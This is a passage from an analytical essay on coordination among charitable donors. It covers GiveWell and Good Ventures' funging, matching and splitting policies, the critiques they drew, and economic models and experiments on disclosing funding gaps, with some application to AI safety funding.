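Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was in Alice's position. In 2014 it planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. It could have waited until individuals gave in December, then topped each charity up to a target. GiveWell rejected this approach because an individual's choice of charity would then have made no difference. If an individual had given a dollar for bed nets, Good Ventures would have given a dollar less for nets and a dollar more for something else.

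So Good Ventures committed its money first. Before the giving season, GiveWell's *Our updated top charities* announced that the foundation would give $5 million to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds bednets, $5 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and smaller sums to other charities. Good Ventures also said it would not give them more over the next six to twelve months just because other donors had given less than expected. GiveWell had used forecasts of individual giving when it advised on these grants, but once they were announced, no individual's decision could change them that season.

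GiveWell also would not post running totals during the season, because it didn't want each gift to a charity to prompt another donor to hold back. It would, however, announce when a charity looked certain to raise as much as it could use well.

A harder case concerned the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which helps governments treat people for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. A donor who had privately told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift thought the maximum should be $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the gift towards its target, it would ask other donors for $1 million less, and SCI would end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, GiveWell would have raised $6.3 million without the gift, and SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these figures,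 at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed.

The $1 million gift therefore raised SCI's expected total by $500,000, and the other $500,000 replaced money that GiveWell would have found elsewhere. GiveWell accepted this because donors would have learned to keep their plans secret if it had made full use of the information. The compromise also gave the donor no reason to exaggerate SCI's needs, because the calculation did not use the $8.3 million figure. A reader, David Barry, suggested weighting the two outcomes by how much money each side controlled, which would have given a target of about $6.5 million. Under that rule, only about $220,000 of the gift would have been additional, and a donor might reasonably have kept future plans from GiveWell.

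### Funging, matching and splitting

The sums involved were much larger a year later. According to GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), its four top charities could use a total of $227.5 million, while donors other than Good Ventures would probably give about $15 million by the end of January. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies that Good Ventures could adopt.

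Funging (from "fungible") means filling whatever funding gap remains after others have given. Matching means giving a dollar for each dollar that others give. Splitting means committing to a fixed share of the gap, whatever others do. Suppose a charity has a gap of 100 and a large donor chooses among the three, committing to half the gap if it splits.

| Policy | Charity's total if others give 20 | Charity's total if others give 30 | Gain from the extra 10 |
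|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Splitting | 70 | 80 | 10 |

Funging fills the gap but gives other donors no reason to contribute. GiveWell thought most individuals wouldn't notice this, but it didn't want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it. It also believed that individual giving to its top charities could grow a lot, and that a foundation that always filled the gap would pay far more than it needed to. Matching makes other people's gifts count for more, at least if the offer is genuine, but the foundation's grant then depends on how much individuals give and where. GiveWell chose splitting as a compromise, with Good Ventures covering a large part of each important gap and each dollar from anyone else adding a dollar to the charity's total funding.

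Under the rule for 2015, Good Ventures would give the larger of two amounts, X and half of Y. X was the total of the "must-fund" gaps, which included money that would help a charity develop, for instance by starting work in a new country, and enough for each top charity to receive at least $1 million. Y was the total of a wider set of gaps that included X. GiveWell judged that this wider set was a much better use of money than handing out cash and would appeal to individual donors. GiveWell put X at $24.9 million and Y at $88.8 million, so Good Ventures would give half of Y, about $44.4 million.

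The foundation counted the must-fund gaps towards its half, so it paid for all of them but only about 30% of the rest. Jamie Cassidy, commenting on GiveWell's list of charities, thought this was a mistake. He argued that the foundation's share should be calculated as all the must-fund gaps plus half of everything else, which is about $56.9 million.

The difference of $12.5 million is close to the amount GiveWell expected to leave unfilled at AMF, its top-ranked charity. After the Good Ventures grant, AMF needed another $27.5 million to make it more likely than not that lack of money wouldn't hold it back. Even if all of the $15 million expected from other donors went to AMF, it would be $12.5 million short. It is unclear how many fewer nets AMF provided as a result, because it had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015 and might have spent the money slowly. Still, GiveWell knew that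 its rule would probably leave its best opportunity underfunded for at least that season. Splitting protects other donors' incentives only if the large donor is willing to leave its best opportunity underfunded.

### Nageeb Ali's mixed scheme

In May 2016, GiveWell asked S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, about splitting. He had not come across it before but thought it was defensible (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali*, 2016). He said economists had paid it little attention, partly because they study what fundraisers do, and fundraisers mostly use matching.

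Ali liked that the large donor moves first. When everyone gives at once, donors have to guess what others will give, whereas individuals who already know what Good Ventures will give can see how much is left for them to fund. In the game above, moving first would also give Alice an advantage. If she could only fund the project or refuse, she would publicly refuse, Bob would pay, and she would get 16 to his 12. By committing to half, she gives up 2 and Bob gains 2.

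Ali also mentioned the 1/n rule, under which each of n people who can't communicate takes on 1/n of a task. If everyone follows it, they raise exactly the right amount. But the rule doesn't specify who counts as one of the n people. Good Ventures owes half if the individual donors together count as one party, and almost nothing if each of them counts separately.

He agreed that funging would discourage individuals from giving, though perhaps not for a couple of years. In experiments, people respond slowly to a change in incentives, but their behaviour gradually moves towards what theory predicts. This delay makes the effect of funging difficult to test. Michael Dickens, a reader of GiveWell's 2015 post, suggested trying different policies in different years. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied that a year or two of data would not remove his concern about the long run.

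Ali and GiveWell discussed a compromise in which Good Ventures would fund half of a charity's gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of the remainder using a published formula. The formula might be to fill half of it. If the gap is 100 and individuals give 20, Good Ventures gives 50 and then another 15, and the charity gets 85. If individuals give 30, the charity gets 90. The extra 10 from individuals adds only 5 because Good Ventures gives 5 less.

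Another suggestion, to guarantee that at least 80% of the gap gets filled, sounds similar but creates quite different incentives. If individuals give 20, Good Ventures tops the charity up to 80. If they give 30, the charity reaches 80 without a top-up. The extra 10 adds nothing, exactly as under pure funging, and a gift counts in full only once individuals have given more than 30. Someone giving early in the season can't tell whether the total will pass that point. Under the half-the-remainder formula, a small donor knows in advance what her gift will do, though the formula leaves a larger gap than the guarantee when individuals give less than 10 in this example.

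### Gaps that carry over to the next year

Under splitting, each dollar donated adds a dollar of funding within a single season. Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2016) that this may not hold over several years.

Suppose a charity's unfilled needs carry over to the next year, and the large donor pays half of the remaining gap each year. A small donor gives $1,000 after the large donor has made its first grant. The next year's gap is $1,000 smaller than it would have been, so the large donor gives $500 less. That leaves the following year's gap $500 smaller, so it gives $250 less, and then $125 less the year after. Over those three years, the large donor has gradually offset $875 of the small donor's gift, which has added only $125 to the charity's total funding.

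In Shulman's extreme example, a large donor recalculates a charity's $1 billion funding gap every day in December and gives half of what remains. After 31 days, the large donor alone has filled all but about 47 cents of the gap, so another donor's gift on the first day makes almost no difference to the charity's total at the end of the month.

The offset is smaller when some unmet needs disappear before the next year. A child who catches malaria this year for lack of a net does not add to next year's gap. If a share x of the unmet need disappears each year, Shulman's calculation implies that a $100 gift adds 200x/(1 + x) dollars in the long run. That is about $18 when a tenth disappears, $40 when a quarter does, and $67 when half does. A gift can also enlarge later gaps by helping a young charity grow. One of Shulman's readers pointed out that gifts to such a charity might be offset less,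 or might even lead the large donor to give more. The argument therefore applies best to established charities with large, lasting needs, such as GiveDirectly.

GiveWell had partly anticipated the problem in its 2014 post. It accepted that a gift to a charity might lead Good Ventures to give that charity less the next year, but called the link indirect and rough because circumstances changed a lot from year to year and GiveWell tended to recommend grants in round numbers. Rounding doesn't reduce the average effect, however. If Good Ventures rounds to the nearest million, a gift that would otherwise cut its next grant by $500 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of cutting it by $1 million. Unpredictable changes in a charity's needs are a stronger argument, because they weaken the link between this year's funding gap and next year's.

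Shulman suggested that the large donor could pay half of each year's new funding gap and ignore any gap left from earlier years. A small donor's gift would then have no effect on later grants. But the large donor would also never go back to fund older needs, so more of them would stay unmet.

### Whether half is a fair share

Another critic, Hoffman, argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that if Good Ventures was going to insist on a fair share, it should pay much more than half. Hoffman's longer series, *GiveWell*, includes the calculation. Good Ventures had about $10 billion to draw on, and giving away 5% a year would come to $500 million. Other donors had given GiveWell's charities about $40 million in 2015. If each side pays in proportion to its means, Good Ventures' share is 500/540, or about 93%. Hoffman allowed for 2015 having been an unusually good year for individual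 giving, but still put the share well above 80%.

This comparison favours Hoffman's conclusion, because it sets everything the foundation could give to any cause against what individuals gave to GiveWell's charities alone. But the conclusion still holds after a fairly large correction. Individuals' total giving would have to be about $125 million, three times Hoffman's figure, before Good Ventures' share fell to 80%, and $500 million before it fell to half. GiveWell counted $110.1 million in actual gifts to its recommended charities in 2015, so if $40 million came from others, Good Ventures supplied about 64%.

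Karnofsky replied that today's giving was the wrong measure. He expected individual giving to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures funded everything, so a fair share had to reflect what individuals might give over many years. He thought half was within the plausible range, and it was obviously a round number, so donors could see that GiveWell had not based it on a forecast of their giving. This is a reasonable defence of choosing a simple figure, but it doesn't show that half is better than, say, 80%, which is just as round.

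A critique published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objects to splitting as unfair. According to the critique, small gifts still make no difference if other large funders step in when Good Ventures holds back, and if they don't, students have to pay for nets that billionaires could easily afford. GiveWell's estimates partly answer the first point, since GiveWell had already subtracted the money it expected charities to raise from other sources. The second point is hard to answer for anyone who thinks people should pay according to their means.

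Hoffman also objected that GiveWell had assumed the worst about its donors, and compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, a player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, is usually a good strategy. Good Ventures could have funded the top charities in full, trusted others to use their money well, and surveyed donors to see whether they were shirking. GiveWell based its case for splitting on incentives, and its post cited no instance of individuals withdrawing.

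The analogy doesn't quite fit the giver's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate with someone who has just refused to cooperate with you leaves you better off immediately. But in the giver's dilemma, if Bob refuses to fund the shared project, Alice can punish him only by refusing too, and she then gets 8 instead of 12. Other donors might reasonably doubt that Good Ventures would withdraw from a malaria charity to punish them. This gives some support to committing to a limited share before anyone has refused to contribute. Karnofsky also rejected the idea that splitting was adversarial, saying that GiveWell had been trying to reach roughly the outcome that it and individual donors would have agreed on if it could have talked to all of them.

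The most important disagreement was about what individuals would do with their money if Good Ventures paid for everything. Karnofsky thought Good Ventures' extra dollars would do slightly more good at the top charities than if it saved them. But he thought individuals' dollars would do less good elsewhere, and guessed that this loss was larger than the gain. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 at a top charity and 0.9 if Good Ventures saves it. Filling the $12.5 million left at AMF would then gain 1.25 million. But suppose full funding also led individuals to move their $15 million to things worth 0.5 per dollar, and Good Ventures replaced it. This would lose 0.4 on each of those dollars, or 6 million. Full funding would do more good overall only if the individuals' alternatives were worth more than about 0.82 per dollar.

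Hoffman was more optimistic about those alternatives and about how many donors would leave, though neither side had measured either. But Karnofsky wrote, in a comment that Hoffman quotes, that many of the donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' other grants. To these donors, money that the foundation saved on nets was worth much less than nets, like the second choice that was worth 6 to Bob but only 2 to Alice.

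Hoffman also said that splitting misled people, because it implied both that Good Ventures considered these charities among its best options and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully. Hoffman thought both were unlikely to be true with $10 billion available, and proposed that GiveWell offer refunds to donors who felt deceived. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had openly said the gap existed because Good Ventures would not pay more than what it considered its share. Anyone who read the 2015 post would have known this, but someone who saw only that AMF needed $27.5 million could easily have missed that a single foundation could have paid and chose not to.

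A later part of Hoffman's *GiveWell* argues that large funders crowd out other people's attention more than other people's money. Hoffman had heard people in effective altruism dismiss a promising area because it was on Open Philanthropy's to-do list, although this meant that nobody there had yet found time to examine it. The evidence is anecdotal, but a donor who dismisses an area for this reason may be making a mistake even by her own standards. If she expects a large funder to support a project once someone has evaluated it, her early support could keep the project running until then.

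### What replaced splitting in 2016

Good Ventures stopped using the formula after one year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explained that Good Ventures would give the top charities $50 million, an amount chosen by judgement and not tied to the size of their funding gaps. He still favoured splitting as the default for the most difficult coordination problems, but it was not used to set this amount.

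Karnofsky had changed his view of the foundation's alternatives. He compared each grant with the "last dollar", the least valuable dollar the foundation would eventually give away. In 2015 GiveWell had assumed that this dollar would do about as much good as a cash transfer to a very poor person, which made the top charities look clearly better. By the end of 2016, Karnofsky tentatively guessed that the last dollar would do more good than the top charities. He imagined four developments that might reveal billions of dollars' worth of much better opportunities, for instance in reducing risks from advanced AI or helping animals. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities, there was a 34% chance that at least one would. That chance alone would make the last dollar about 1.7 times as good as the top charities on average.

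This removes the giver's dilemma, at least for Good Ventures. Alice faces it only if she would rather pay for the shared project herself than see it fail. Once her own second choice is worth more to her than the project, she prefers not to fund the project whatever Bob does, and Bob has no reason to wait for her. On this reasoning alone, Good Ventures would have given the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, similar to the previous year's amount, largely because his view was unstable and he thought sudden cuts would make it hard for charities and other donors to plan. He also felt that a foundation of this size should give a significant amount to proven ways of helping poor people. Hoffman considered this sort of compromise inconsistent, and wanted Good Ventures either to fund the charities fully or to phase out its support.

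Setting the grant by judgement also weakened Shulman's objection, because a gift that shrank a gap no longer automatically reduced the next year's grant. But from 2016 individual donors had to rely on Good Ventures' account of its own reasoning, whereas under the 2015 formula anyone with GiveWell's list of gaps could work out how much Good Ventures would give.

Coordination took up nearly all the time Karnofsky had set aside in 2016 for deciding how much to give the top charities, partly because critics had focused on the issue. He regretted this and concluded that the value of the last dollar mattered more, both for that decision and for the foundation's giving as a whole.

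GiveWell later offered individual donors a different way to avoid waiting for one another. Its top recommendation for 2019 was to let GiveWell allocate their gifts each quarter to whichever top charity could do the most with them. Donors who accept this give up control over their second choice as well as their first, so none of them gains by leaving the others to fund the favourite.

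## What theory predicts when a funding gap is disclosed

In 2015 GiveWell told donors how much more money its top charities could use and how much good it expected that money to do. Donors have reason to respond differently to these two kinds of news, since how well a charity works doesn't determine how much more money it can use. News about productivity can raise or lower total giving, depending on how the project's returns diminish. News about the size of the gap is more likely to help, because donors can give more when the need is large and less when it is small, though total giving may still fall.

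### News about productivity

A small change to the standard model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a dollar kept is always worth 1 to a donor, however many she has. If a project receives G in total, each donor gets a benefit of t·v(G), where t is the project's productivity and v describes how the benefit grows with the total. She gives as long as the next dollar brings her more than 1 in benefit, so the total settles where

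t·v′(G) = 1.

Here v′(G) is the slope of v, the benefit from the next dollar when t is 1. Extra donors don't raise this total, because nobody has a reason to add to it once others have reached it.

Let t be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Donors who don't know which will act as if t were 2, the average. Donors who know will give less when t is 1 and more when it is 3. The table shows the result for three hypothetical projects, all with diminishing returns.

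| Benefit, v(G) | Total if donors don't know t | Total if t is 1 | Total if t is 3 | Average total with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln G | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2√G | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 4G − G²/2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.67 | 3.33 |

Disclosure leaves the average total unchanged for one project, raises it for another and lowers it for the third. So knowing that returns diminish isn't enough to predict how disclosure will change the average total.

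With v = 4G − G²/2, the value of the next dollar falls linearly and reaches zero when the total is 4. Good news raises funding by only 0.17 because the total is already close to 4, while bad news lowers it by 0.5. With v = 2√G, the next dollar always has some value. Good news raises funding by 5 and bad news lowers it by 3.

Donors will bring a project's total to G only if its productivity is at least 1/v′(G). For the logarithm, this threshold is G, so each further dollar requires the same increase in productivity, and good and bad news cancel out. For 2√G, the threshold is √G, which rises more and more slowly, so good news has the larger effect. For the project that fills up, the threshold is 1/(4 − G), which rises faster and faster, so bad news has the larger effect. A research group that could use only two more hires probably resembles the project that fills up, while a new field with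 many unexplored questions may be closer to 2√G.

Disclosure can also benefit donors without changing the average total they give. With ten donors and the logarithmic project, it raises their combined welfare (the benefits to all ten minus what they give) from about 11.9 to 14.5, because more of the money arrives when it is most productive.

### News about the size of the gap

Higher productivity makes every dollar more useful, whereas a larger gap means the project can use more money before extra dollars stop helping. Suppose each donor's benefit from total giving G is dG − G²/2. The next dollar is then worth d − G to each donor, so the project runs out of uses for money when G reaches d. Suppose also that there are ten donors and that d is equally likely to be 2 or 6.

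Donors who know d give until d − G equals 1, so the total is 1 when the need is small and 5 when it is large. Donors who don't know d act on its average of 4 and give 3 in total. The expected total is 3 either way, but the donors' combined welfare is 92 with disclosure and 72 without. The gain of 20 comes entirely from matching the money to the need. With n donors, the gain is n·Var(d)/2, where Var(d) is the variance of d, which measures uncertainty about the need and equals 4 here. Disclosure therefore helps most when donors are very unsure how much a project needs.

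The example unrealistically assumes that surplus money does harm. When d is 2, the last dollar of a total of 3 makes things worse, whereas a real lab could leave it in the bank. If surplus money is useless but harmless, uninformed donors give more. Once the total passes 2, another dollar helps only if the gap is large, so its expected value is half of 6 − G, which equals 1 when G is 4. Without disclosure, donors therefore give 4 in case the need is large. Disclosure cuts the average total from 4 to 3, so a fundraiser who looked only at income would think it was a mistake, but it raises combined welfare from 86 to 92.

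Disclosure does not reduce free riding in this example. The ten donors would do best as a group by giving a total of 1.9 when the need is small and 5.9 when it is large. They actually give 1 and 5, so the project ends up 0.9 short in both cases.

In practice, donors may also infer something about productivity from a published gap. A donor who hears that a lab still needs $5 million late in the year may conclude that the need is large, or that other donors looked at the lab and were unimpressed. The effect on her gift depends on which conclusion she draws.

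### How disclosure can leave everyone worse off

*Information Disclosure and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Teoh, 1997) shows that the prospect of more disclosure can make every member of a group worse off, before anyone knows what the news will be, by lowering the contributions they can expect. Being given information can't, on average, make a person deciding alone worse off, since she can always ignore it.

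The project that fills up is a simple example of this, though it is not Teoh's own model. Disclosing t lowers the average total from 3.5 to 3.33, which saves the donors about 0.167 between them but reduces each donor's expected benefit by about 0.083. Two donors would each save 0.083 and break even, but ten would each save only 0.017 and end up worse off. The donors were already giving less than was best for the group, and disclosure makes the shortfall larger on average.

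Teoh also finds that disclosure can become more or less desirable as the number of contributors changes. The examples above include both cases. With the project that fills up, disclosure helps a single donor, makes no difference to two and hurts any larger group. With v = 2√G, a lone donor gains 1 from disclosure, while each of ten donors gains 1.9, because a larger group shares the cost of the extra giving.

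A lab may end up revealing its productivity even when disclosure reduces donations on average. If it had to choose before learning its productivity, it would prefer silence, which raises 3.5, to disclosure, which raises an average of 3.33. But if it learns that its productivity is 3 and can prove it, it raises 3.67 by telling donors. Donors who expect labs with a productivity of 3 to do this will conclude that a silent lab has a productivity of 1 and will give it only 3. Donors therefore learn the lab's productivity either way, and the average donation falls to 3.33.

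A high enough cost of disclosure prevents this. Proving its productivity raises the lab's income by at most 0.67, from 3 to 3.67. If the proof costs more than that, even a good lab stays silent, donors learn nothing from its silence, and the total returns to 3.5. Teoh similarly concludes that regulation or competitive problems that make disclosure more costly may, on average, increase the provision of public goods and improve welfare.

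Donors may also do best with a rough rating rather than the exact value. *Information revelation in a public goods game* (Jones, 2011) studies two donors who each give everything or nothing. Each dollar given returns m dollars to each donor, and m is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.7 or 1.5. The pair gains from giving whenever m is above 0.5, but a self-interested donor gives only if she expects m to be above 1. A third party can tell donors the exact value of m or only whether it is "high" (0.7 or 1.5) or "low" (0.1). The table shows each donor's final amount per dollar she started with. The row for donors who learn nothing follows from the same rule for giving.

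| What donors learn | m is 0.1 | m is 0.7 | m is 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The exact value | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Only "high" or "low" | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.8 |

Donors who learn nothing about m expect an average of 0.77 and keep their money. Donors who learn its exact value give only when it is 1.5. Donors who learn only that m is high expect 1.1 and give. The pair would want them to give even when the true value is 0.7.

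Jones suggests that charity ratings of one to four stars, often criticized as too simple, may be useful because they are simple. Jones also describes earlier work by Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky, in which a government that knows how far the benefits of a public good spread may do better not to disclose it. The argument for vagueness holds only when the values fall in the right range, however. If the top value were 1.2, "high" would mean an average of 0.95 and nobody would give even to the best project. In Jones's laboratory test, the rough rating raised earnings in two sessions and lowered them in the other two.

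### Projects that need a minimum sum

Some projects are threshold public goods, which yield nothing until total gifts reach a minimum. For example, a research group may be unable to open without a full year's budget. Information about the size of the gap matters more for these projects, because a gift that leaves the project short may achieve nothing.

*You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) describes a game in which two players have 10 each and can give 0, 5 or 10. If their combined gifts reach a threshold, each player receives 15; otherwise the gifts are lost. When the threshold is 10, either player could meet it alone, but each would rather the other did. When it is 20, both have to give everything, and neither wants to give unless the other does. A small gap therefore tempts the players to free ride, while a large one requires them to trust each other.

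Suppose the players know only that the threshold is equally likely to be 10 or 20. If both gave 10, the project would certainly succeed and each would end up with 15. But if one gives 10, the other does better by giving nothing. She keeps her 10 and still receives 15 half the time, for an average of 17.5. In the best equilibrium, each gives 5, the project succeeds half the time, and each player averages 12.5.

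If they learn the threshold first, they can each give 5 when it is low and 10 when it is high. They end up with 20 or 15, an average of 17.5, and the project always succeeds. They may not manage this, because both giving nothing is also an equilibrium when the threshold is 20, and a player who doesn't trust the other may prefer to give nothing.

*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) shows that this kind of failure is common. When donors know the cost, they provide the good efficiently in every equilibrium except those where another equilibrium would leave all of them better off. When the cost is uncertain, they often provide too little in every equilibrium. A large amount of uncertainty always causes this, and for some distributions of the cost even a tiny amount does.

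However, greater uncertainty about the threshold can raise contributions. *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (McBride, 2006) shows that this happens for a large class of distributions if the good is valuable enough. An earlier version (McBride, 2004) adds that greater uncertainty lowers contributions if the good's value is low.

An example with ten donors shows why. Each can give one dollar or nothing, and loses the money if the project fails. In one case the funding threshold is equally likely to be $4, $5 or $6, and in the other it is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 9. The average is $5 in both cases. A donor's dollar matters only if it is the one that reaches the threshold, and the chance of that is one in three with the narrow range and one in nine with the wide range.

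| Value of the project to each donor | Most they will give, threshold 4 to 6 | Most they will give, threshold 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |

If the project is worth 5 to her, a one-in-nine chance that her dollar matters is worth only 0.56, so she keeps the dollar. If the project is worth 10, the chance is worth 1.11, so she gives. The donors then keep giving until they have covered the highest possible threshold.

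On this reasoning, publishing a more precise estimate of the funding gap for a very valuable project would reduce gifts from 9 to 6. Donors would be better off, because the project would succeed either way and they would save 3. For a less valuable project, the same precision could determine whether they give at all. The experiment in the 2004 version of McBride's paper gave the predictions only moderate support.

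In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2009) model donors who get their money back if gifts fall short of a project's cost, and who each know only their own value for the project. The cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to some maximum, so every dollar raises the chance of success by the same amount. If a donor values the project at v and expects others to give z in total, she does best to give (v − z)/2, or nothing if v is below z.

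Suppose two donors each value a project at an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the project's cost is between 0 and 2. Each donor gives 0.17 on average, and the project goes ahead 17% of the time, although it would be worth funding 50% of the time. With n donors, an outside gift crowds out less than n/(n + 1) of its size, so the figures in the earlier logarithmic example, 67% for two donors and 90% for nine, are upper limits here.

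Uncertainty about other donors' values slightly increases average giving. If both donors are known to value the project at 0.5, each gives 0.167. If each is equally likely to value it at 0 or 1, each gives 0.2 on average, because a donor who values it at 1 gives more, while a donor who values it at 0 can't give less than zero. Barbieri and Malueg conclude that free riding is the main cause of the shortfall in their model, and that donors' ignorance of one another's values does not cause it.

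### Donors who decide whether to find out

Disclosure does little if donors don't read it. Krasteva and Yildirim (2013), in *(Un)Informed charitable giving*, cite a 2010 survey of 4,000 Americans with incomes above $80,000, which found that only 35% did any research before donating. They explain this by adding a step to Barbieri and Malueg's model. A donor doesn't know what the project is worth to her until she spends time or other resources finding out, for example by reading the charity's website.

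An uninformed donor gives what she would give if she knew her value to be average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and she expects others to give 0.4, so she gives 0.05. If she does the research, she gives 0.25 when her value turns out to be 0.9 and nothing when it turns out to be 0.1, which averages 0.125 if the two are equally likely. Research raises her expected gift because a high value increases it by 0.2, while a low value reduces it by only 0.05, since she can't give less than zero.

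When more donors are informed, each expects the others to give more and so gives less herself, but the total still rises. With 100 donors whose values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected total is 0.50 if no donors are informed and 0.83 if all are.

Donors can also free ride on research, since someone who plans to give very little has little reason to study the project. In a numerical example from Krasteva and Yildirim, the expected share of donors who do the research is 100% when there are five donors, 91% when there are ten, and 8% when there are a hundred. The expected number who do it falls only slightly between ten donors and a hundred, from about nine to about eight. Expected total giving rises from 0.48 with five donors to 0.56 with ten, then falls to 0.51 with a hundred.

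If a charity briefs some donors personally, the other donors expect them to give more, and so do less research of their own. As long as some of these other donors would still do research, the briefings don't change the expected total of donations. Making the information easier for everyone to get does raise that total. A public list such as grantmaking.ai may therefore raise more money than private calls to a few donors, at least where some donors already look into projects on their own.

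In this model, an outside grant discourages donors from researching the project, because donors who expect to give less have less reason to learn about it. The charity can end up with less money than before. With ten donors, if only some do research, each dollar of the grant reduces gifts by about $1.11. A matching grant has the opposite effect, because it makes research more worthwhile.

Improving a project can also reduce the total it is expected to raise. Krasteva and Yildirim give an example in which changes to a project raise its average value to donors from 0.64 to 0.67 but also make its value more similar from one donor to the next. Donors then have less reason to find out how much the project is worth to them. The share who do so falls from 61% to 14%, and the expected total falls slightly.

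These results apply when a project is worth different amounts to different donors. If it were worth the same v to everyone, ten donors who knew v would give 10v/11 between them. Good news would then raise the total as much as equally bad news lowered it, so disclosure would not change the average. In this model, donors' research into a project therefore raises average giving only because they value the project differently. AI safety donors do disagree about which kinds of research are worth funding, so some of what they learn from reading about a lab bears only on its value to them personally, but whether the lab's method works is the same for all of them.

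### Self-interest, a single project and an honest source

Most cases in which disclosure does harm depend on donors being self-interested. Impartial donors who agree with one another act like a single donor, so free information can't make them worse off on average. If t is 1, ten such donors would give a total of 3.9 to the project that fills up, and if t is 3, they would give about 3.97. The average is slightly below the 3.95 they would give without knowing t, but their combined welfare is slightly higher. If most large AI safety donors are roughly impartial, a fall in gifts to a lab after it publishes its funding gap is not in itself a reason for concern. Donors who are partly self-interested and partly impartial are harder to predict. Stangenberg and Xu mention an experiment in which information about returns increased giving in less generous groups and reduced it in more generous ones.

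Most of these models also contain only one project, so any money that donors withhold goes to their own spending. The two impartial donors in the earlier example had 60 to split between a lab and malaria nets. Suppose they measure the good done as t·ln(lab's total) + ln(nets' total), where t is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they don't know t, they give the lab 40. If they know it, they give the lab 30 when t is 1 and 45 when t is 3, an average of 37.5. Disclosing t therefore reduces the lab's expected income even though total giving is fixed, and the donors expect to do more good.

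Disclosure also affects how likely donors with different second choices are to wait for each other. In the earlier game between Alice and Bob, the shared project was worth 10 to each and went unfunded 36% of the time if they both decided at random. Suppose the project might be worth either 8 or 12, and they learn which. It then goes unfunded 56% of the time when it is worth 8 and 25% when it is worth 12, for an average of 41%. Each donor's average payoff still rises slightly, from 11.2 to 11.25, because the project goes unfunded more often when it is worth less.

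Finally, donors have to believe what they hear. A lab that can't prove its claims has a reason to call itself highly productive even if it isn't, and donors who realise this will ignore the claim. Such a lab also has a reason to exaggerate its funding gap. In the example with ten donors, a lab that needs little could raise 5 instead of 1 by claiming to need a lot, as long as donors believed it. If donors stopped believing such claims, they would go back to giving 3 whatever the lab said, and the whole gain of 20 would be lost. Well-informed donors also have a reason to exaggerate a project's quality, because they benefit from the gifts of those they persuade.

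Donors can also choose whom to listen to. In *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, Innocenti and Rohde (2025) report that when people in a German survey panel could pick their own source, they mostly chose the more pessimistic one and gave less as a result.

Jones avoided dishonesty by paying the third party the average of the donors' earnings and letting it choose only how precise to be. Few sources of information about AI safety funding have the same incentives and limits. The Center on Long-Term Risk and Forethought each published their own estimate of how much money they needed. A large grantmaker may know better than most donors whether such an estimate is right, but it also saves money if other donors fill the gap.

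## What experiments found when the funding gap was disclosed

In theory, disclosing a funding gap can raise or lower giving, depending on how selfish donors are and what happens to surplus money. In *Coordination and free-riding problems in the provision of multiple public goods*, Takeuchi and Seki (2020) tested this in the laboratory by telling only some groups how many gifts each of two projects could use. Disclosure directed gifts to the project that could use more of them but didn't increase the number of gifts. When the gap was small, hardly anyone gave.

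### Two projects with limited room

The players were 112 students at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, in groups of four. In each round, a player had 500 points and could give them all to project A, give them all to project B, or keep them. Each project had a funding gap, which was the number of gifts it could use: one, two or three. Each gift within the gap returned 250 points to every member of the group, including the giver, and any gift beyond it was lost.

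At the start of each round, a computer randomly chose one of six pairs of gaps: one and one, two and two, or, in either order, one and two or one and three. The two gaps never added up to more than four, so a group could always fill both. Twelve groups saw the gaps before deciding, while the other 16 saw a blank space instead. After deciding, all the groups saw the gaps and what each member had done. Each group stayed together for ten rounds.

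A self-interested player never gives, whether or not the gaps are disclosed, because a gift costs her 500 points and returns at most 250 to her. For players who want to maximize the group's total payoff, a useful gift turns 500 points into 1,000. They fill both gaps exactly if they know them. Otherwise, they have to decide based on how likely each gift is to be useful. The first gift to a project is always useful. The second is useful half the time, so on average the group gets back the 500 points it costs. The third is useful one time in six, so on average it loses points. These players would therefore make one or two gifts to each project whatever the gaps were. On average, disclosure would raise their group's gain, compared with nobody giving, from 1,000 points a round to about 1,667.

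A group's members would have needed to give about 83% of the time to fill both gaps in every round. The students gave much less often. More than half of them gave in the first round, with or without disclosure, and the share then declined. Over all ten rounds, students gave 34.8% of the time with disclosure and 37.5% without it, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

Although the averages were similar, the groups that knew the funding gaps responded strongly to how large the gaps were. The table compares them with the 37.5% average for the groups that didn't know the gaps and so couldn't adjust to them.

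| Gifts the two projects could use | Players who gave, with disclosure | Difference from 37.5% | Effect of disclosure in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | −29.7 points | −20.9 points |
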